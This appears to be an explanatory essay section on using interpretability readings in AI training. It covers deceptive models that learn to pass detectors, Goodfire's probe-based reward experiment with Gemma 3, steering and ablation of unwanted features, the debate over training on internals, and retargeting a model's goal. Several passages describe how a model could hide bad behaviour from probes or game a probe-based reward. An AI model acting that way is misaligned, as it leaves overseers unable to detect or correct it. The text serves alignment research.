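Around 2020, Hubinger worked on a plan, which he left unfinished, to start with a weak model that isn't deceptive and keep the overseer's judgement in the loss as the model grew. He hoped that a model would have to become visibly unacceptable before it could become deceptive, so training could correct it in time. He didn't expect the plan to work on a model that was already deceptive. One reader objected that training might only make the bad behaviour harder to detect, and Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns. ARC hopes to train a model against an estimate of its risk, and faces a similar problem.

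Training on a reading can make it less reliable, because training may change what the reading measures without changing the property that developers care about. In the first filtering example, 20% of the models were bad, but only 2.7% of those that passed the detector were. If training taught every model to pass the detector and changed nothing else, 20% of the models that pass would still be bad. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that training on a reading may also produce fewer bad models. Even if the detector becomes useless, training on it does better than filtering if it brings the share of bad models below 2.7%. According to the post, this is most likely early in training, when a model is too weak to fool the test and its values haven't settled. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger.

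### A probe that grades corrections

The most detailed experiment comes from Goodfire. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, tried to reduce the number of false claims that Google's Gemma 3 12B model makes in long answers. Checking every claim with a larger model and a web search is expensive, so they trained probes to imitate those checks using Gemma's own activations. Training then worked like this:

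1. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and a second estimates how likely each is to be false.
2. When the estimate is high, the system asks the model, in a separate context, to maintain, retract or correct the claim.
3. A frozen copy of the original model reads the response. Further probes on the copy's activations estimate the probability that the response has dealt with the mistake.
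4. This probability, multiplied by scores for legibility and relevance, is the reward, and reinforcement learning updates the model to get more of it.

Running the probes on a frozen copy of the model prevents the easiest exploit. If the probes ran on the model being trained, training could raise the reward by shifting the model's activations while it kept writing the same false text. Because the copy never changes, the model can affect the reward only through the text it writes. It could still learn to write text that the probes misclassify.

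The complete system reduced false claims by 58%, but most of this didn't come from a change in how the model normally writes:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims to begin with | 10 |
| With corrections inserted in its text, the model makes fewer false claims afterwards | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions resolve false claims | 13 |

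These figures also depend on generating 32 responses to each suspect claim and using the probes to pick one. With the same monitoring and with corrections inserted in its text, the original model made roughly 31% fewer false claims without reinforcement learning. So the probes were clearly useful, but the main evidence that training on them improved the model itself is the 10 points and the better corrections.

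The trained model made about as many checkable claims per answer as before (63.4 on average, compared with 63.6), so it didn't get those 10 points by saying less. Its scores on ten standard tests stayed within about a point, except for MMLU, which fell from 69.2 to 67.2. The probes also picked good corrections about as well from the trained model's activations as from the frozen copy's, which suggests that they could still read the information after training. Rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, and the researchers estimate that the web-search checks would have cost about $344,000.

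In another comparison, they generated 256 responses to each suspect claim with the untrained Gemma, then picked one using either the probes or scores Gemma was asked to write. The probes' choices were right nearly 15 percentage points more often, so Gemma's activations contained information about its mistakes that its written scores lacked.

This experiment doesn't test the difficult case of Christiano's problem, because the probes learned from answers that a larger model could check online, so the information was accessible in his sense. If the larger model was wrong, the probes learned to reward the same mistake. The larger model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, also judged the final results, using much the same prompts and tools as for the training labels. Prasad and colleagues checked many of its verdicts by hand, but results from a different judge or a replication by another group would be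 better evidence. All seven authors work at Goodfire, which sells interpretability research and announced a new round of investment in February 2026, the month the paper came out.

### Choosing what a model learns from an example

Goodfire presents this work as an early example of what it calls intentional design. Developers would look at what a model is about to learn from each training example and decide whether to allow it, instead of training the model, testing it and adjusting the training method.

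In Goodfire's illustration, a model trains on texts that solve maths problems in the voice of a pirate. Each text pushes the model to get better at maths and also to talk like a pirate. To separate the two, Goodfire uses the features of a sparse autoencoder. If feature $i$ has activity $a_{i,t}$ at token $t$ and direction $d_i$, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at that token, the feature's share in the update is roughly

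$$s_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_{i,t}\,(d_i \cdot g_t)$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens. The largest values show which features the example would strengthen or weaken. The list includes pirate speech but also things that nobody meant to teach, such as encouraging language and sentences that begin with "So".

Goodfire reports that removing only the pirate direction from each gradient fails, because the model learns another way to represent pirate speech. Every text in the example is in pirate speech, so the loss stays high unless the model learns it.

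Goodfire mentions two methods that change the activations during training, not only the gradient. In preventative steering, developers add the direction for an unwanted trait during training and remove it afterwards. If the trait is talking like a pirate, the added direction already makes the model talk that way, so gradient descent is less likely to build the habit into the weights. Concept ablation instead removes the direction during training, so the model has to learn the task without it.

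In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and worked on concept ablation, explains when such methods might succeed. Gradient descent usually takes the easiest route, so if the data fit both a lesson the developers want and one they don't, the intervention only has to make the unwanted lesson harder to learn than the wanted one. The data in Zhao and colleagues' grammar experiment, for example, fitted two rules. But if the model can do well only by getting around the intervention, the intervention has to be very robust. Nanda says concept ablation seems to work somewhat. He expects this approach to help most when training on a narrow bad habit would otherwise make a model behave badly in general.

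Goodfire says its current techniques can shape relatively simple behaviours and rewire small circuits. It eventually wants to specify complicated computations, but that requires understanding the circuits first, and the features may change meaning during training.

### The dispute over training on readings

Some people in AI safety call the use of interpretability in training "the most forbidden technique" and want to reserve interpretability for the final examination of a model. Developers already train on a model's outputs, and if that teaches the model to hide something, they can still look at its written reasoning and its internals. If they also train on the internals and the bad behaviour disappears, they may have no independent way to check whether the model is just hiding it.

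Nanda thinks this is too sweeping. All training optimises some imperfect stand-in for what developers want, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow that for outputs but forbid it for internals. Some goals may also be easier to specify in terms of a model's internals, such as that it should do something for the right reasons and not because it has detected a test. He isn't sure that interpretability is useful yet as a final check on a trained model. He doesn't trust any existing lie detector for models, and he considers the use of interpretability in Anthropic's release documents experimental.

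He is more worried about methods that keep retraining the probe as the model trains. When a frozen probe no longer detects the property, the model may still represent it in a way that a new probe could find. If developers replace the probe every hundred steps, they keep pushing the model away from each new representation, until perhaps no simple probe works. Replacing the probe would probably also make the training more effective, so people might be tempted to do it.

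The way the probe is used in training also matters, but people disagree about which method does more damage. If developers calculate gradients through the probe, the gradients show exactly how to change the model to fool it. If the probe only provides a reward, as in Prasad and colleagues' experiment, training can find a way to fool it only by trial and error. Nanda therefore expects the reward method to do less damage. One commenter expected it to do more, since exact gradients would probably break only that probe, whereas a trick found by trial and error might work on others too. Another point in the discussion was that ordinary reward models are already much like probes, because they apply a simple formula to a language model's last activations. Developers have trained on reward models for years without any obvious harm to interpretability.

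Goodfire proposes keeping separate methods for training and testing. Training tools run on every example, so they need to use little compute, as sparse autoencoders do. A developer tests a finished model only once, so testing can use slower tools, such as activation oracles and AI agents that investigate the model. Goodfire acknowledges that the proposal is hypothetical and would need extensive testing before developers used it on their most capable models. It also acknowledges that different tools may rest on the same assumptions about how networks represent things, so if one tool misreads a model, the others could too. The tools it would reserve for testing are also far from reliable, as the Taboo experiments with activation oracles showed.

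AuditBench could help measure how well this separation works. Researchers could train its models against one detection method, then measure how much the planted behaviour decreases and how much worse the other methods become at finding what remains. If the other methods still worked, it would be much easier to argue for training on readings. But a good result on planted behaviours might not carry over to deception that a capable model has learned by itself.

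Nanda wants researchers to do experiments like this before anyone decides. A critic replied that AI companies won't wait for the experiments. If a method seems to stop a model from cheating, the critic expects companies to use it unless someone has already shown that it merely hides the cheating. Nanda answered that other researchers could easily run that test. He also doubts that companies will adopt these methods soon, because they would have to change complicated training systems. Others in the discussion thought the changes would take a few days.

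The argument is partly about Goodfire's business. One critic couldn't see where its investors expected more than $1.2 billion of profits to come from, if not from helping the leading AI companies with training. Nanda thought relying on those companies would be a poor plan, since there are only about five of them and they could develop the methods themselves. He believed, from talking to Goodfire, that its main plan was different.

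### Changing a model's goal

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, proposed a more direct use of readings in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. He assumes that a capable model contains a general process for searching through possible plans, and that the goal of this search can be changed. He also assumes that the model has learned concepts close to the ones people use. With good enough tools, developers could then:

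1. find the model's own concept for what they want it to pursue, such as "what the user intends";
2. find the search process;
3. connect the two, so that the model searches for plans that achieve this goal.

If developers could set a model's goal directly, they would not have to reward the model until it seems to have the right one. Wentworth calls this "retargeting the search". It works for a simple chess program that looks through many moves and scores the resulting positions. If someone replaces the scoring rule with one that counts the program's pawns, the program favors moves that keep them.

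A reader objected that retargeting the search works poorly even in chess if the program is strong. Stockfish, one of the best, relies on shortcuts for judging whether a move helps to win, and on tables of solved endgames. Neither would help if its goal were instead to keep as many pawns as possible. Another reader made the same point about neural networks. If a model has time to compare only ten plans, what it does depends mostly on how it comes up with those ten, and that process may be full of shortcuts suited to its old goal. This reader thought the systems we should worry about probably don't contain a search that developers could retarget.

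Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the surroundings rather than the goal. In a maze, for example, it helps to prefer steps that reduce the straight-line distance to the destination, wherever that is. He also pointed to people, who can take on almost any task. One colleague's job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. The second reader still doubted that anyone could retarget an adult human by editing the brain.

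Studies of language models have found something like a small goal that researchers can change. When Lindsey and colleagues activated "green" at the start of a line of verse, Claude 3.5 Haiku often wrote the whole line to lead up to that word. But this goal lasted for one line, and finding it is weak evidence on whether a model has one overall aim. Gurnee and colleagues could make Sonnet 4.5 call a Spanish passage French, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. If a model's aims are similarly spread out, developers could change the goal it reports without changing its habits.

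Retargeting also needs much better readings than the other uses do. Knowing only that a model has active features for making pathogens is enough to reject the model or question it further, but not to install a new goal. Wentworth accepts that developers would still have to choose the right goal, and that giving a superintelligent system a slightly wrong one could be disastrous. Developers would probably also have to repeat the edit during training, before a bad goal had time to form. They would then face the same problem Goodfire had with pirate speech, because gradient descent could rebuild the old goal elsewhere in the model whenever that lowered the loss.

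If models have no general search, Wentworth thinks they may not be very dangerous. This assumes that dangerous planning requires one, which nobody has established. A model with thousands of specialised habits for achieving particular outcomes might do a lot of harm without having a single goal that anyone could edit.
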